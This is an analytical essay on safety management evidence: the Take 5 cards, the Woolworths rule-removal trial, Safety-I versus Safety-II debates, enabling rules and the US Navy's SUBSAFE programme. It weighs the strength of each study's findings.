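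Banning Take 5 cards may just move the paperwork elsewhere. When one site banned them, workers wrote more on other documents, such as permits. In a separate trial that reduced the use of permits, managers told workers to put more effort into their Take 5s. A company that counted only cards would have missed the extra paperwork and judged the ban a complete success.

*Should We Cut the Cards?* confidently concludes that the Take 5 does not improve safety in any of the ways people expect, and that workers misuse it wherever companies require it, but it studied only one site, which is too few to establish that. It also cites an eye-tracking experiment elsewhere, in which fewer than half of the people looking for hazards in pictures used the questionnaire provided. But another company might use the cards differently. In a forerunner of the Take 5 in Quebec's mines, supervisors checked the workplace,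 discussed safety with the miners and filled in the card themselves. The paper replies that requiring sign-off on every Take 5 would turn it into a permit and take many more supervisors. That is a good reason not to require sign-off for every task, but a company could still require it for the dangerous ones.

### Taking the rules out of supermarkets

*The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) reports on a trial at 30 stores of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, in and around Brisbane, from September 2015 to October 2016. The trial divided the stores into three groups of ten. The control group changed nothing. The second group could drop every safety process, procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require. The third group could do the same, and its managers also attended three workshops on managing safety differently and had help with the change.

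The stores' main cut was the "safety pack", a monthly set of department checklists, team activities and legal requirements such as fire evacuation. Of the 20 stores that could stop using it, 19 did. Staff in these stores rated their managers as better at empowering people. Staff in the group with workshops also felt more in control of safety than staff in either of the other groups. Several managers said they now spent their time talking to staff instead of chasing signatures.

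Lost-time injuries, which keep someone off work, fell significantly in the group with workshops (*p* = 0.03). If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 3% of the time. Oberg reports no such fall in the group that only removed the rules. Both groups removed the same rules, so if the trial reduced injuries at all, the workshops, either by themselves or combined with the removal, are a better explanation than the removal alone.

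The report does not mention random allocation, and the stores in each group seem to be close together, so anything else that changed in one part of the city, such as a new area manager, could have affected the result. A significant fall in only one group doesn't show that this group improved more than the others. If injuries fell by 50% in one group and 35% in another, only the first fall might be statistically significant, even though the difference between them could easily be chance. Ten supermarkets also have few serious injuries. If they had 20 one year and 10 the next, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in twenty.

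Oberg argues that extra attention probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the researchers carried out the same research activities in every group. But the workshops were themselves extra attention, and only one group had them. Managers in the trial stores also thought head office was dealing with their requests faster. One store had reported faulty box cutters as a hazard and got to try different knives, and a manager asked why it had taken the trial to get things replaced. Safer knives could prevent injuries even if nobody filled in a checklist.

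The stores' complaints suggest that some hazards had little to do with the safety pack or its removal. One store reported a leaking produce cabinet on a Friday, Sunday and Monday. A customer slipped on Monday night, and the technician came on Tuesday. Another manager wrote that the company had cut preventive maintenance to save money. Faster repairs might have helped these stores more than any change in paperwork.

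The trial also does not show that the deleted rules were useless. A rule that prevents one death in a thousand store-years would make no visible difference in 20 stores over one year. Still, 19 stores dropped the safety pack, and the report describes no rise in injuries. Other companies could try something similar where the hazards are modest and the law still covers the worst of them.

### Decluttering at Logan Water

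Logan Water, which builds and renews water infrastructure south of Brisbane, began a decluttering project with its contractor Downer and the Griffith researchers in 2018. According to Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, the first stage, which looked at routine renewal work, found that safety documents had little to do with keeping workers safe and that crews managed safety through their own culture and processes. It also estimated that removing clutter could save 20% of site supervision costs and 5% of total construction costs on renewal programmes.

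The second stage, which began in 2019, examined five controls in a more complex setting. The project recommended removing generic content from inductions and pre-start meetings, and focusing method statements on important decisions about controls. It recommended keeping permits, but warned that they tend to accumulate clutter. It also recommended abandoning the company's version of the Take 5. The Take 5 finding is probably not independent of *Should We Cut the Cards?*, because the Logan Water alliance funded that study and was its main research partner.

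Logan Water allowed the fully decluttered system only for routine work by contractors with an established safety record, and kept the traditional system for new or complex projects. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If decluttered projects later have fewer injuries, that may be because Logan Water chose easier jobs and better contractors for them.

Water Source gives no injury figures, so its statement that the new approach will not compromise safety is a prediction. The savings are also estimates, but they are still relevant to a company deciding whether to declutter, because a routine that costs 5% of the construction budget should have to bring more benefit than one that costs almost nothing.

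### Practices that hospital staff consider low in value

Hospitals have mostly studied clutter by asking staff about it. Halligan and colleagues surveyed 1,041 healthcare workers, who complained about paperwork and duplication. They also said that some practices existed to protect the organization or its staff from blame, much as the construction workers said of the Take 5.

The researchers recruited participants partly through other participants and asked only about low-value practices. Like the 2026 classification of clutter in construction, the survey can therefore help identify which practices to test first, but not what share of safety work is useless. Before removing a form that nurses dislike, a hospital could track a sample of completed copies to see who reads them and what those readers do as a result.

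### Inspections that reduced injuries

The strongest evidence that formal safety oversight can work comes from California. The state's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in hazardous industries for inspection at random, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could treat the inspections as an experiment. Their 2012 paper in *Science* compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

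Random selection of workplaces for inspection makes the California study more convincing than the Woolworths trial. Inspectors normally go to workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, where injuries might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad year. Inspected firms may still have become more reluctant to report injuries. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so underreporting would not readily explain why the cost of injuries fell more than their number.

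The result is evidence that outside pressure to comply can do more than produce paperwork. It doesn't show whether companies need their internal audits, Take 5s and 60-page method statements. A government inspector can walk through a workshop, see an unguarded saw and fine the owner, while an internal auditor may check only whether the company has a procedure for guarding saws. The experiment tested inspections as a whole, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from checking documents and how much from looking at the machines.

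In 2007, Lynda Robson and colleagues searched for studies of entire safety management systems and found 23 relevant articles. Only 13 were good enough to include, and they rated just one of these as high quality. The results were mostly positive, though some studies found no effect, and none found harm. The reviewers concluded that there was too little good evidence to recommend for or against the systems. A company that volunteers for a safety management system may already have managers who care about safety and who might have reduced injuries without it.

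Some official bodies are more confident that safety management works. HSSIB's *culture follows structure* (2026), from the organization that investigates patient safety in England, credits formal safety management with "transformative reductions in harm" in aviation, nuclear power and rail. Those industries did become much safer, but they also installed better equipment over the same decades. On the railways, for example, automatic train control can stop a train without relying on the driver to know the safety policy. Separating the effect of management systems from that of equipment requires comparing similar operations.

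### Why the evidence is thin

Serious accidents are rare, so small trials can't detect modest changes in their rate. Suppose researchers compare two equally large groups of workers, using the usual 5% significance level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the injury rate, they need about 50 injuries in the comparison group. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% reduction, roughly the effect of the Californian inspections, they need about 1,500.

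Logan Water's projects involve up to 600,000 hours of work a year. At 2 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours, that comes to 6 a year, so a comparison group of this size would need 250 years to reach 1,500 injuries. A trial that counted only deaths would take far longer. A procedure may therefore be worth keeping even if a small trial finds no difference in injuries after a company removes it, and a new procedure may help even if a small trial finds no benefit.

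Rae and colleagues want researchers to study work instead of accidents, partly because there is far more of it to observe. A site might see one serious injury in several years, but thousands of tasks in a month. Researchers can check whether a safety card changes a plan or an audit leads someone to repair a machine guard. A routine that never has such an effect can't be preventing injuries in that way. Even when it does, researchers still have to show that the new plan or the repair makes the work safer.

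Many studies also lack a fair comparison. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024) suggests that safety auditing may have failed to improve outcomes in New Zealand, where workers were about twice as likely to be killed as in Australia between 2016 and 2022. New Zealand's law requires company directors to check that their firms comply, and many use audits to do this. But New Zealand modelled this law on Australia's, so the law is unlikely to explain Australia's lower death rate. In Wassenaar's figures, New Zealand's rate also fell by about a quarter between 2016 and 2022, and nobody knows what it would have been without the audits.

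The same few people produced much of the evidence against safety routines. Rae helped introduce the term "safety clutter", co-wrote the Take 5 study and both audit studies, and helped supervise the Woolworths trial. Dekker co-wrote the audit studies and was the trial's principal supervisor. The Woolworths report states in advance that the company is expected to stop treating safety as "a bureaucratic accountability". Woolworths paid for Oberg's doctoral scholarship, and Logan Water's alliance funded the Take 5 trial but had no role in analysing the data.

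Researchers' expectations don't make their findings false. A researcher who expects the Take 5 to fail can still accurately report that a worker filled in next week's cards in the canteen. Expectations matter more when researchers have to choose which behaviours to count and how to group the results, or explain why injuries fell in only one group of stores. Advocates of safety management systems have the same problem when they explain why accident rates fell in their industries.

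Large companies could run much better trials. A construction client with 200 sites could stop requiring Take 5 cards at half of them, chosen at random, while keeping permits and physical protection for dangerous work at every site. Evaluators with no stake in the result could decide beforehand what to measure, including changed plans, time spent on site and serious injuries. They would also need to check whether the paperwork had moved to other forms. After a year, the client could extend the change, reverse it or continue the trial, with better grounds for its decision than most companies had for introducing the cards.

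## Safety-I, Safety-II and their critics

Rae and colleagues want researchers to study ordinary work, partly because serious accidents are too rare to teach them much. Erik Hollnagel, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, went further and proposed a new definition of safety. Most people call an operation safe if few things go wrong, a view Hollnagel named Safety-I. Under his alternative, Safety-II, an operation is safe if as many things as possible go right. He draws different advice from these seemingly equivalent definitions about what to investigate and how to treat people who depart from procedure.

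### One workaround, two investigations

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) set out both views for healthcare in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. They point out that when a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, safety managers study the failure and largely ignore the 9,999 successes.

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as safety | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right |
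| How accidents happen | Something fails or malfunctions | Everyday adjustments combine in an unexpected way |
| What to study | Accidents, incidents and known risks | Ordinary work, especially frequent events |
| People who depart from procedure | Mainly a hazard to control | A resource, because their adjustments keep the work going |

Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that Safety-I assumes people can understand a system by taking it apart and that each part either works or fails. They say these assumptions may hold for a pump but not for an emergency department. A doctor who read and applied a fifty-page guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. Work succeeds because people adjust it to the conditions, and the same kind of adjustment sometimes leads to harm.

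Suppose a hospital requires nurses to scan a patient's wristband before giving a drug, so that the computer can confirm the patient's identity. The wristbands often get wet and won't scan, so the night nurses keep spare printed barcodes at their desk, scan those instead, and ask each patient to confirm their name. This works for two years, until a drowsy patient nods at the wrong name and gets somebody else's drug.

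A Safety-I investigator would trace the error back to its cause and find that the nurse did not scan the wristband. The hospital might then ban the spare barcodes, retrain the nurses and count errors to see whether they fall. A Safety-II investigator would begin with the two years in which the workaround succeeded. It got drugs to patients on time, and it was fairly safe because the nurses knew most of their patients by sight. On the night of the error, the nurse used it as usual, but six patients had just arrived from another ward and she didn't know them. The hospital might then buy waterproof wristbands and send an extra nurse whenever a group of patients moves.

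This example gives Safety-II too much credit, since any competent investigator would ask why the nurses needed spare barcodes. The approach is more useful before an accident. Somebody who spent an ordinary night on the ward could have noticed the wet wristbands before anyone got the wrong drug. But an observer who saw the workaround succeed forty times might also have recommended it to other wards.

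### Safety-II, Safety Differently and the clutter critique

People often group Safety-II with related ideas as the "new view" of safety, a term Dekker coined, according to PSNet's summary of *The 'new view' of human error*. Grouping these ideas hides some important differences between them.

Safety-II is a theory of what safety is and how accidents happen. Safety Differently, which Dekker set out in a 2014 book of that name, is more of a programme for managers. Managers are meant to treat workers as the people who can solve safety problems, to look for both injuries and the capacity to do work well, and to see safety as a responsibility to workers instead of something to report upwards. The clutter critique is the narrower claim that some activities done in the name of safety don't make operations safer.

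In their podcast episode *What is the full story about Safety-I and Safety-II?*, Provan and Rae advise listeners to separate a new theory from its criticism of existing practice. This helps here because one can accept the clutter critique without accepting Safety-II. Rae and Provan define the safety of work as the prevention of injury, which is a Safety-I definition. An engineer who thinks safety means the absence of accidents can therefore scrap the fifth site induction because it controls no hazard that the other four miss.

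A company can also accept Safety-II and still create more clutter. It might make every crew submit a monthly form listing three things that went right, and then never read the forms. The pressures that produce clutter, such as client contracts and fear of blame after an accident, would remain after managers adopted a new definition of safety.

In the Woolworths trial, injuries fell significantly only in stores that had both fewer rules and workshops on managing safety differently, which partly separates the two ideas.

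### What safety staff would do instead

Safety-II gives safety staff little practical guidance. Provan, Woods, Dekker and Rae (2020) tried to provide some in *Safety II professionals*. They contrast two ways of managing safety, which they call centralized control and guided adaptability.

Under centralized control, the organization decides in advance how to work safely and tries to make everyone work that way. Its safety staff assess hazards, write procedures, check compliance, investigate accidents and report the results. The paper cites a survey of 5,495 safety practitioners in 12 countries, which identified 22 tasks that more than 60% of respondents performed in every country, including checking compliance with procedures and auditing people's behaviour. Provan and his co-authors argue that no plan covers everything, so workers have to depart from it. If managers respond by demanding stricter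 compliance, workers hide what they do, and the gap between the plan and the work grows.

Under guided adaptability, the organization still plans, but it expects to revise the plan as conditions change. The authors propose seven activities for safety staff. In the hospital example, a safety adviser might do them as follows:

- **Explore everyday work:** spend nights on the ward and find out where the work differs from the procedure.
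- **Support local practices:** decide with the nurses which adjustments to encourage and which to stop.
- **Reduce conflicts between goals:** negotiate for more staff, or fewer admissions, when the ward is overloaded.
- **Move information between departments:** tell the people who buy wristbands that the barcodes fail when wet.
- **Imagine future conditions:** work out what would happen if six new patients arrived at once.
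- **Help managers make sacrifices for safety:** persuade them to postpone routine work when there are too few nurses.
- **Help people learn:** study surprises that the staff handled well, as well as accidents.

The authors want companies to celebrate sacrifices for safety, such as losing a contract because the bid included the cost of working safely. Much of what they propose would bring safety staff closer to the hazards than updating a risk register does.

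Deciding which adjustments to support is the hard part. Provan and his co-authors warn readers not to underestimate the difficulty, but they give no test for making the decision. An adviser who watches the nurses use spare barcodes still has to judge whether asking for a name is a good enough check.

The authors acknowledge that the proposal is tentative, since they base the new role on their own reading of safety theory and say it probably doesn't reflect current practice. They also expect the role to require considerable influence over line managers, who would be paying people to question their decisions. This is a serious obstacle, because the safety professionals in the 2019 ethnography gave way when their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives.

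### Leveson's case against both views

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-I, Hollnagel's account of existing practice, a straw man, and she also rejects his alternative. She writes that in 40 years as a safety engineer she has never come across an industry that approaches safety that way. Engineers do investigate accidents, but before any occur they also decide which losses to prevent, identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, and try to eliminate or control the hazards in the design. American defence projects have worked like this since the 1950s.

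Her objection is convincing for aircraft and missiles but less so for building sites. She accepts that workplace safety comes closest to Hollnagel's description, and most of the evidence on safety clutter comes from that field. She also agrees with him that investigators commonly explain accidents as linear chains of failures, and she considers this practice a mistake.

Leveson also objects that "goes right" has no clear meaning. A factory can produce more goods, so that more things go right, while its workers develop repetitive strain injuries. Hollnagel could reply that an injury is not an acceptable outcome, so a shift that injures someone hasn't gone right. But then a company has to start as Leveson would, by listing the harms it wants to avoid, before it can count its successes.

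Leveson's most important objection is that studying success doesn't reveal hazards. If leaving a valve open after maintenance could cause an explosion, an engineer can conclude that someone must close it, or can change the design so that an open valve does no harm. The engineer doesn't need to know how people do the rest of the maintenance. Leveson thinks it is impractical to study every way of doing a complex job and check whether any of them is dangerous, so she works backwards from the hazard.

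She sees little point in investigating why drivers usually brake in time, because engineers designed the brakes and already know how they work. Her argument holds for brakes but not for the nurses' workaround, which nobody designed. An analyst who had never visited the ward could identify the hazard of giving a drug to the wrong patient, but would probably assume that the wristband scan controlled it.

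Leveson complains that Safety-II focuses almost entirely on the people who operate a system and neglects its design. In her account, operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant could not act effectively because the tsunami flooded the basement containing the electrical supply they needed. Her alternative, Safety-III, is to design the whole system so that people can vary their work without causing harm. To do that, they need to notice a hazard in time, have accurate information about the state of the system, and have some way of correcting it. On the ward, for example, the computer could display the patient's photograph before the nurse gives the drug.

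A practitioner's blog post, *Safe by design?* (2020), summarizes the disagreement. Leveson thinks it is dangerous to depend on people adapting, because the designers should have controlled the hazards. Researchers in resilience engineering, the field from which Safety-II came, think this dependence is inevitable because complex systems are messy. But Leveson also says that engineers count on operators not to follow procedures blindly, and that no design can prevent every loss. In practice, the two sides differ mainly over whether to start by improving the design or by improving support for the people who use it.

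### Cooper and the missing evidence

Even a sound theory might not reduce injuries when companies apply it. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2022), a review first published online in 2020, reports no peer-reviewed evidence that the new view affects occupational safety and health. The criticism covers Safety-II, Safety Differently, resilience engineering and a related approach called Human and Organizational Performance.

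The lack of evidence for Safety-II is a serious problem for people who criticize the Take 5 because companies adopted it without evidence. They can hardly ask companies to adopt Safety-II without evidence too. But this lack of evidence doesn't show that Safety-II's ideas fail, and conventional practice has a similar weakness. Provan and his co-authors note that there is also no compelling empirical evidence that safety professionals improve their organizations' safety.

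Sherratt and Raiden, in *Taking a New View for Researching Occupational Safety in Construction*, are more sympathetic to the new view but agree that it lacks good empirical studies. They suggest that the ideas may be too new to construction to have been studied much, and that the field's preference for surveys and statistics may have held back the close observation of work that the ideas require. Newness becomes a weaker explanation every year. The preference for surveys and statistics helps explain why researchers know little about how the ideas work on site, but anyone who claims that an approach prevents injuries still has to count injuries.

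Conventional safety management may have helped reduce deaths in British construction. Sherratt and Raiden also report that the rate of fatal injuries fell by about 82% between 1987/88 and 2021/22. For every 100,000 workers, there were 9.3 deaths in the first of those years and 1.63 in the last, although the decline has shown signs of levelling off recently. Better equipment and other changes probably contributed too. Still, a company would be taking a considerable risk if it replaced methods that may have contributed to that fall with untested ones.

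The Woolworths trial tested some of these ideas, but it was too small to be conclusive. Leveson's alternative needs better evidence too. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) recommends it for healthcare and says that industries such as aviation have used it to reduce accident rates significantly. But better equipment also made aviation safer, so aviation's record can't show how much her approach would help a hospital, or whether it would work better there than Safety-II.

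Cooper's other arguments are less persuasive. He argues that resilience is only a by-product of other things, not a property of a system, so Safety-II cannot exist as a concept. But a hospital can observe whether a ward copes with six extra patients without first deciding what resilience is. He also says that the new view's methods are all Safety-I methods, and that its philosophy is so opposed to Safety-I that the two are hard to reconcile. But if the methods are the same, companies should have no trouble combining them, even if the philosophies conflict.

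### Can a company use both?

Hollnagel says that Safety-I and Safety-II complement each other, in reply to critics who fear that he would abandon proven methods. In the 2015 paper, he and his co-authors say that most adverse events are fairly simple and can be dealt with in familiar ways. They say that many existing practices can continue and that people should still "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure". They want Safety-II for the growing number of cases in which the familiar methods don't work.

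Leveson is exasperated that Hollnagel spends most of a book attacking established practices and then says that companies should keep them. The 2015 paper has a similar tension. It states that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work", but a permit that forbids anyone to enter a tank before the air is tested is such a constraint, and it can save lives. To make the two views compatible, Hollnagel would have to weaken the statement to something like "constraints alone are not enough", which few safety engineers would dispute.

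The paper also narrows its claim, which many readers may overlook. It says that people need to make few adjustments in well-understood, well-engineered systems, such as aviation, mining and manufacturing. By this account, Safety-II is most useful in places such as emergency departments, where staff often cannot delay the work or fully specify it in advance. Construction probably falls in between, because its physical hazards are fixed but its sites change constantly.

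A company can combine Safety-I and Safety-II if it decides task by task how to apply them. A hospital could require nurses to confirm every patient's identity and still study how they do it when a wristband won't scan. It could encourage nurses to find better ways of checking but stop them from skipping the check, which would remove the control.

### What a long run of successes can show

The difficulty is greatest when the possible accident is a disaster. In an everyday example from Leveson, her husband always fills the car's tank before he comes home, so she learns from successful trips that she doesn't need to check the gauge, and she stops checking it. One day he doesn't fill the tank, and she is stranded.

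She argues that most major accidents result from this kind of overconfidence. She cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that people looking for more efficient ways of working gradually move towards the boundary of what is safe. They can't see the boundary, and crossing it doesn't always cause an accident, so they may cross it many times and conclude that they are still within it.

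A good safety record may be only weak evidence that a plant is safe, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose two plants each do a dangerous job 1,000 times a year. In the stable plant, the chance of a disaster is always one in a million per job. In the drifting plant, it starts at one in a million but doubles every year as people take more shortcuts. The chance of getting through the first eight years without a disaster is 99% for the stable plant and 77% for the drifting one. A manager who started out thinking a plant was equally likely to be either kind should be only 56% confident that it is stable after 8,000 jobs without a disaster. Over the next two years, the drifting plant has a 54% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 0.2% for the stable one.

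This counts against treating success as proof of safety, but Hollnagel and his co-authors want people to find out how successes happen, not merely count them. If Leveson had asked why the tank was always full, she would have learned that it depended on her husband and might have gone on checking the gauge. Provan and his co-authors similarly want safety staff to look for shrinking safety margins and keep discussing risk when everything seems safe.

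To do this, an observer has to look at something other than the final outcome. On the ward, almost every drug reaches the right patient, so counting correct doses would reveal little. Counting how often the nurses confirm the patient's identity would be more useful. Suppose they skipped this check for 2% of doses last year and 20% this year. An observer who watched 200 doses each year would expect to see about 4 omissions last year and about 40 this year, possibly before any patient had received the wrong drug.

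The observer has to know which check matters, so the hospital also needs to ask Leveson's question of how a drug could reach the wrong patient. Her analysis would identify the check but would not show that nurses had begun to skip it. Neither observation nor her analysis would help much with a hazard nobody had thought of. Leveson accepts that engineers sometimes discover a wrong assumption only when it fails, usually in an odd case that nobody anticipated.

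## When formal procedure makes systems safer

When a hospital has worked out which check stops a drug from reaching the wrong patient, it usually writes the check down so that nurses keep doing it after the people who worked it out have left. Even leading critics of safety clutter accept that written procedures can be useful. In a chapter on rules for safety professionals, Provan and Rae (2019) list six purposes of procedures, including storing what an organization has learned, coordinating people and setting hard limits on dangerous work.

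### The case for writing things down

A written rule can preserve the lesson of an accident after the people who learned it have left. The fitter who knows that a certain valve sticks will retire, but the instruction to check it can stay in the maintenance manual. The manual should also give the reason for the check, or later managers may not dare to remove the rule, a problem Amalberti described in aviation.

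Formal rules can also help people who disagree with their managers. On the Norwegian railways, senior managers did not react to repeated warnings about the Røros line. A rule could have required a named manager to answer any such warning in writing within a month. With that rule, the managers could still have refused to pay for automatic train control, but the managing director would have found it harder to say later that he didn't remember being warned.

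People working to a deadline are badly placed to judge whether to miss it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that safety will not always take priority when it conflicts with other goals unless safeguards require it. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to an important launch for the space station. An engineer who looks at that countdown all day will find it harder to ask for a delay than someone whose job does not depend on the launch date.

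Finally, a specific rule lets others check whether a promise has been kept. An inspector can check whether a shipyard has a test record for every pipe joint, but not whether it "takes flooding seriously". Hale, Borys and Adams point out in *Safety regulation* that an inspector can see whether a machine guard is in place without waiting for an accident. This may be one reason randomly assigned government inspections reduced injuries in California. *Safety regulation* also notes the pressure for specific rules where people have little time to decide or must predict what others will do, such as which side of the road they will drive on.

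These are reasons to have some rules, but a company with 60-page method statements could cite all of them, so it also needs a way to tell good rules from bad ones.

### Enabling and coercive rules

*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) tried to explain why studies of formal rules contradicted each other. In an electronics firm and a radio station, having more written rules was associated with more stress and absence, but among forest rangers, formal work procedures were associated with greater job satisfaction. Adler and Borys argued that researchers had focused too much on the number of rules and too little on the kind. Enabling rules help employees master their tasks, while managers use coercive rules to force effort and compliance from employees.

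The distinction comes from the design of machines. In the 1970s, Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that users walked away from paper jams. Xerox could not build a copier that never jammed, so it redesigned the machines to help users understand what was happening inside and clear jams themselves. Jams then mattered much less, even if they happened as often as before.

Adler and Borys identified four features that distinguish enabling procedures from coercive ones. The first is repair, meaning that workers can deal with breakdowns and correct a procedure that doesn't fit. At one firm with a certified quality system, engineers wrote procedures that workers had to sign like contracts, and secret workarounds were common. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own jobs and wrote down the best method with their supervisors. When someone departed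 from the method, the plant took it as a sign that either the worker needed training or the method needed revision.

Internal transparency means users can see how a process works and why its rules exist. One company's product development manual could include the best completed example of each document as well as the blank form. Global transparency means people can see how their task fits into the wider operation. NUMMI, for instance, told employees how it would judge their suggestions and let them check on each suggestion's progress.

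Flexibility means users can choose between approved ways of working. At another company, engineers short of time were secretly skipping steps in the procedure for changing a design. A task force found that some steps were safe to skip in some cases, so it wrote four versions of the procedure and guidelines for choosing between them.

The permit for entering a storage tank is an invented example of how the features might apply to a safety rule. Both versions forbid entry until the crew has tested the air.

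| Feature | Coercive permit | Enabling permit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | If the gas meter fails, the crew must wait for the safety office | The crew can fetch a spare meter and follow instructions for checking it |
| Internal transparency | The permit only orders a test | The permit explains which gases collect in the tank and how quickly they can return |
| Global transparency | The crew sees only its own form | The crew can see which pipes other teams have closed and who could reopen them |
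| Flexibility | One procedure covers every entry | One procedure covers a single entry and another covers repeated short entries |

The enabling permit would help the crew from the first section, who go in and out eight times because their hose keeps snagging. It is at least as strict as the coercive permit and might require more air tests.

Managers can still misuse a well-designed procedure. One company built a system to track design changes, but some managers used it to pressure their own engineers and criticize rival departments. A senior manager had to insist that people use such procedures "as tools, not weapons". Adler and Borys also say that enabling rules are possible only where employees share the organization's goals. Safety seems likely to be a shared goal, because neither the crew nor the company wants anyone to suffocate, but their interests diverge when another air test would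 delay the job.

The theory is about employees' attitudes, not accident rates. Workers may resent a rule that saves their lives, or like a flexible one that lets them take too many risks. The theory is still relevant to safety because people who find a procedure useless are more likely to comply only superficially or secretly work around it.

### Revising the rules

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, found two models of rules in research published since 1986. In the top-down model, experts write fixed, comprehensive limits, and managers try to suppress violations. In the bottom-up model, the workers are the experts, rules are local and changeable, and knowing how to adapt them is a large part of competence. Both models have weaknesses. In a hospital, for example, the expert who writes a rule may never have seen a patient wristband that won't scan, and the nurse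 who adapts the rule may not know what else it protects against.

Hale and Borys propose a cycle that draws on both. In the version that Hale, Borys and Adams describe, the company does the following:

1. Monitor how people use the rules and give them feedback.
2. Evaluate how well the rules work, including errors, violations and exceptions.
3. Enforce the good rules.
4. Carry out the work under the rules and deal with exceptions.
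5. Redesign or scrap bad and superfluous rules.
6. Analyse how the activity could go wrong and decide which controls need rules.
7. Write the rules.
8. Test, approve and store them.
9. Explain them and train people to use and adapt them.

The order of the steps varies. A rule that works goes from evaluation to enforcement, while a bad one goes to the fifth step and may return in a new form or be dropped. For example, one vehicle check asks drivers of electric cars to confirm that the fuel cap is on. A manager who only monitors completion will find every form filled in, but one who also asks about exceptions will learn that some drivers are making false entries, and can delete the question for electric cars.

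Many companies neglect the fifth step, although the simple model of clutter given earlier shows how much difference retiring old requirements makes. Under the cycle, someone is responsible for finding these requirements.

Hale and colleagues argue that when an outside regulator sets detailed rules, a company can no longer evaluate a bad rule and scrap it, and may comply in form only. If the regulator instead sets goals, or requires the company to assess its own risks, the company can keep revising its detailed rules. But small firms often ask for simple instructions because they lack the staff to turn a general goal into a procedure. The paper grew out of a report for the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, and it focuses more on the burden of regulation than on its benefits.

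The cycle sounds sensible, but Hale and Borys proposed it for field testing and did not report that it had reduced accidents. Defenders of demanding formal programmes usually cite the US Navy as evidence that such programmes can prevent disasters.

### How SUBSAFE works

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people on board. According to *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), a court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had failed and let seawater into the engine room. The crew couldn't reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding, and spray short-circuited the electrical systems, which shut down the reactor. When the crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, moisture froze in the air system and blocked the airflow.

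The submarine had about 3,000 joints of this type. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. If those joints were typical, more than 400 were substandard, but the Navy let the submarine sail. The investigators also found that records of the work done on the submarine were incomplete or missing.

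The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the loss of USS Thresher. It limited the programme to two aims: keeping the hull watertight and ensuring the crew can control and recover from flooding. Other programmes cover fire, weapons, reactor safety and ordinary workplace injuries. The narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical and lets a worker asked to document a joint see which disaster the record is meant to prevent.

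A submarine needs a SUBSAFE certificate, which the Navy grants only on the basis of "objective quality evidence". This means statements of fact about the quality of a product or service, based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. An ultrasonic reading from a joint would qualify. The programme does not use estimates of accident probability, because they usually can't be verified. The Nimrod team's "Tolerable" rating for a fire hazard would not have qualified either without verifiable facts to support it.

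An inspector can't see most flaws in a welded joint from outside, so the required evidence includes tests of the joint itself. Without that evidence, even a perfect joint can't be certified, which can seem excessively bureaucratic. The Navy also has to keep the certificate valid, so whenever workers disturb a critical system, they must record what they did, sign for it and show that they have restored the system to its certified condition.

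SUBSAFE divides authority between three groups. Programme managers are responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, but they can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety and quality group enforces the requirements and can challenge the other two. In his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan identified himself as the head of the engineering office with authority over the technical requirements. Leveson reports that when programme managers complain that SUBSAFE will stop them from delivering a submarine, the requirements prevail. The Norwegian railway's head of safety had no such power to enforce requirements over managers' objections.

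A SUBSAFE audit team of 20 to 30 people starts by assuming that a shipyard or office complies, and tries to confirm it. People in the programme call this "Trust everybody, but check up." The approach seems to invite the confirmation bias that Leveson criticizes in safety cases, but about 80% of the auditors come from other SUBSAFE facilities, so they know the work well enough to recognize a problem. They must base a finding on a clear violation or label it an operational improvement.

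In 1986, the programme concluded that it had become complacent and that its audits, which covered only individual ships, were not rigorous enough. It began auditing every level of the organization every two years, including headquarters, where staff from the shipyards and other field sites audit the people who normally audit them.

### What the submarine losses can prove

Leveson counts 15 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Her text lists 454 deaths, although a chart in the same chapter lists 473. The Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines in the nearly fifty years between the program's start and her book, compared with the roughly 15 it would have lost at the earlier rate.

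Comparing losses before and after SUBSAFE makes the programme look more effective than it was, because submarines had already become safer before it began. Four of the 15 earlier losses came between 1941 and 1944, and only three came between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE. The Navy lost the Scorpion in 1968, after the programme had started, but the submarine was not certified because the Navy had shortened its overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections.

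The strength of the evidence for SUBSAFE depends on whether the Scorpion is counted. If SUBSAFE made no difference and a loss was equally likely in every year from 1945 to 2010, the chance that all three of the other losses would come before June 1963 is roughly 2%. With the Scorpion as a fourth loss, the chance that at least three of the four would come before then is roughly 7%. This is moderate evidence that something improved, but the figures overstate its strength. The Navy started the programme because of a loss, so the earlier period was bound to end with one.

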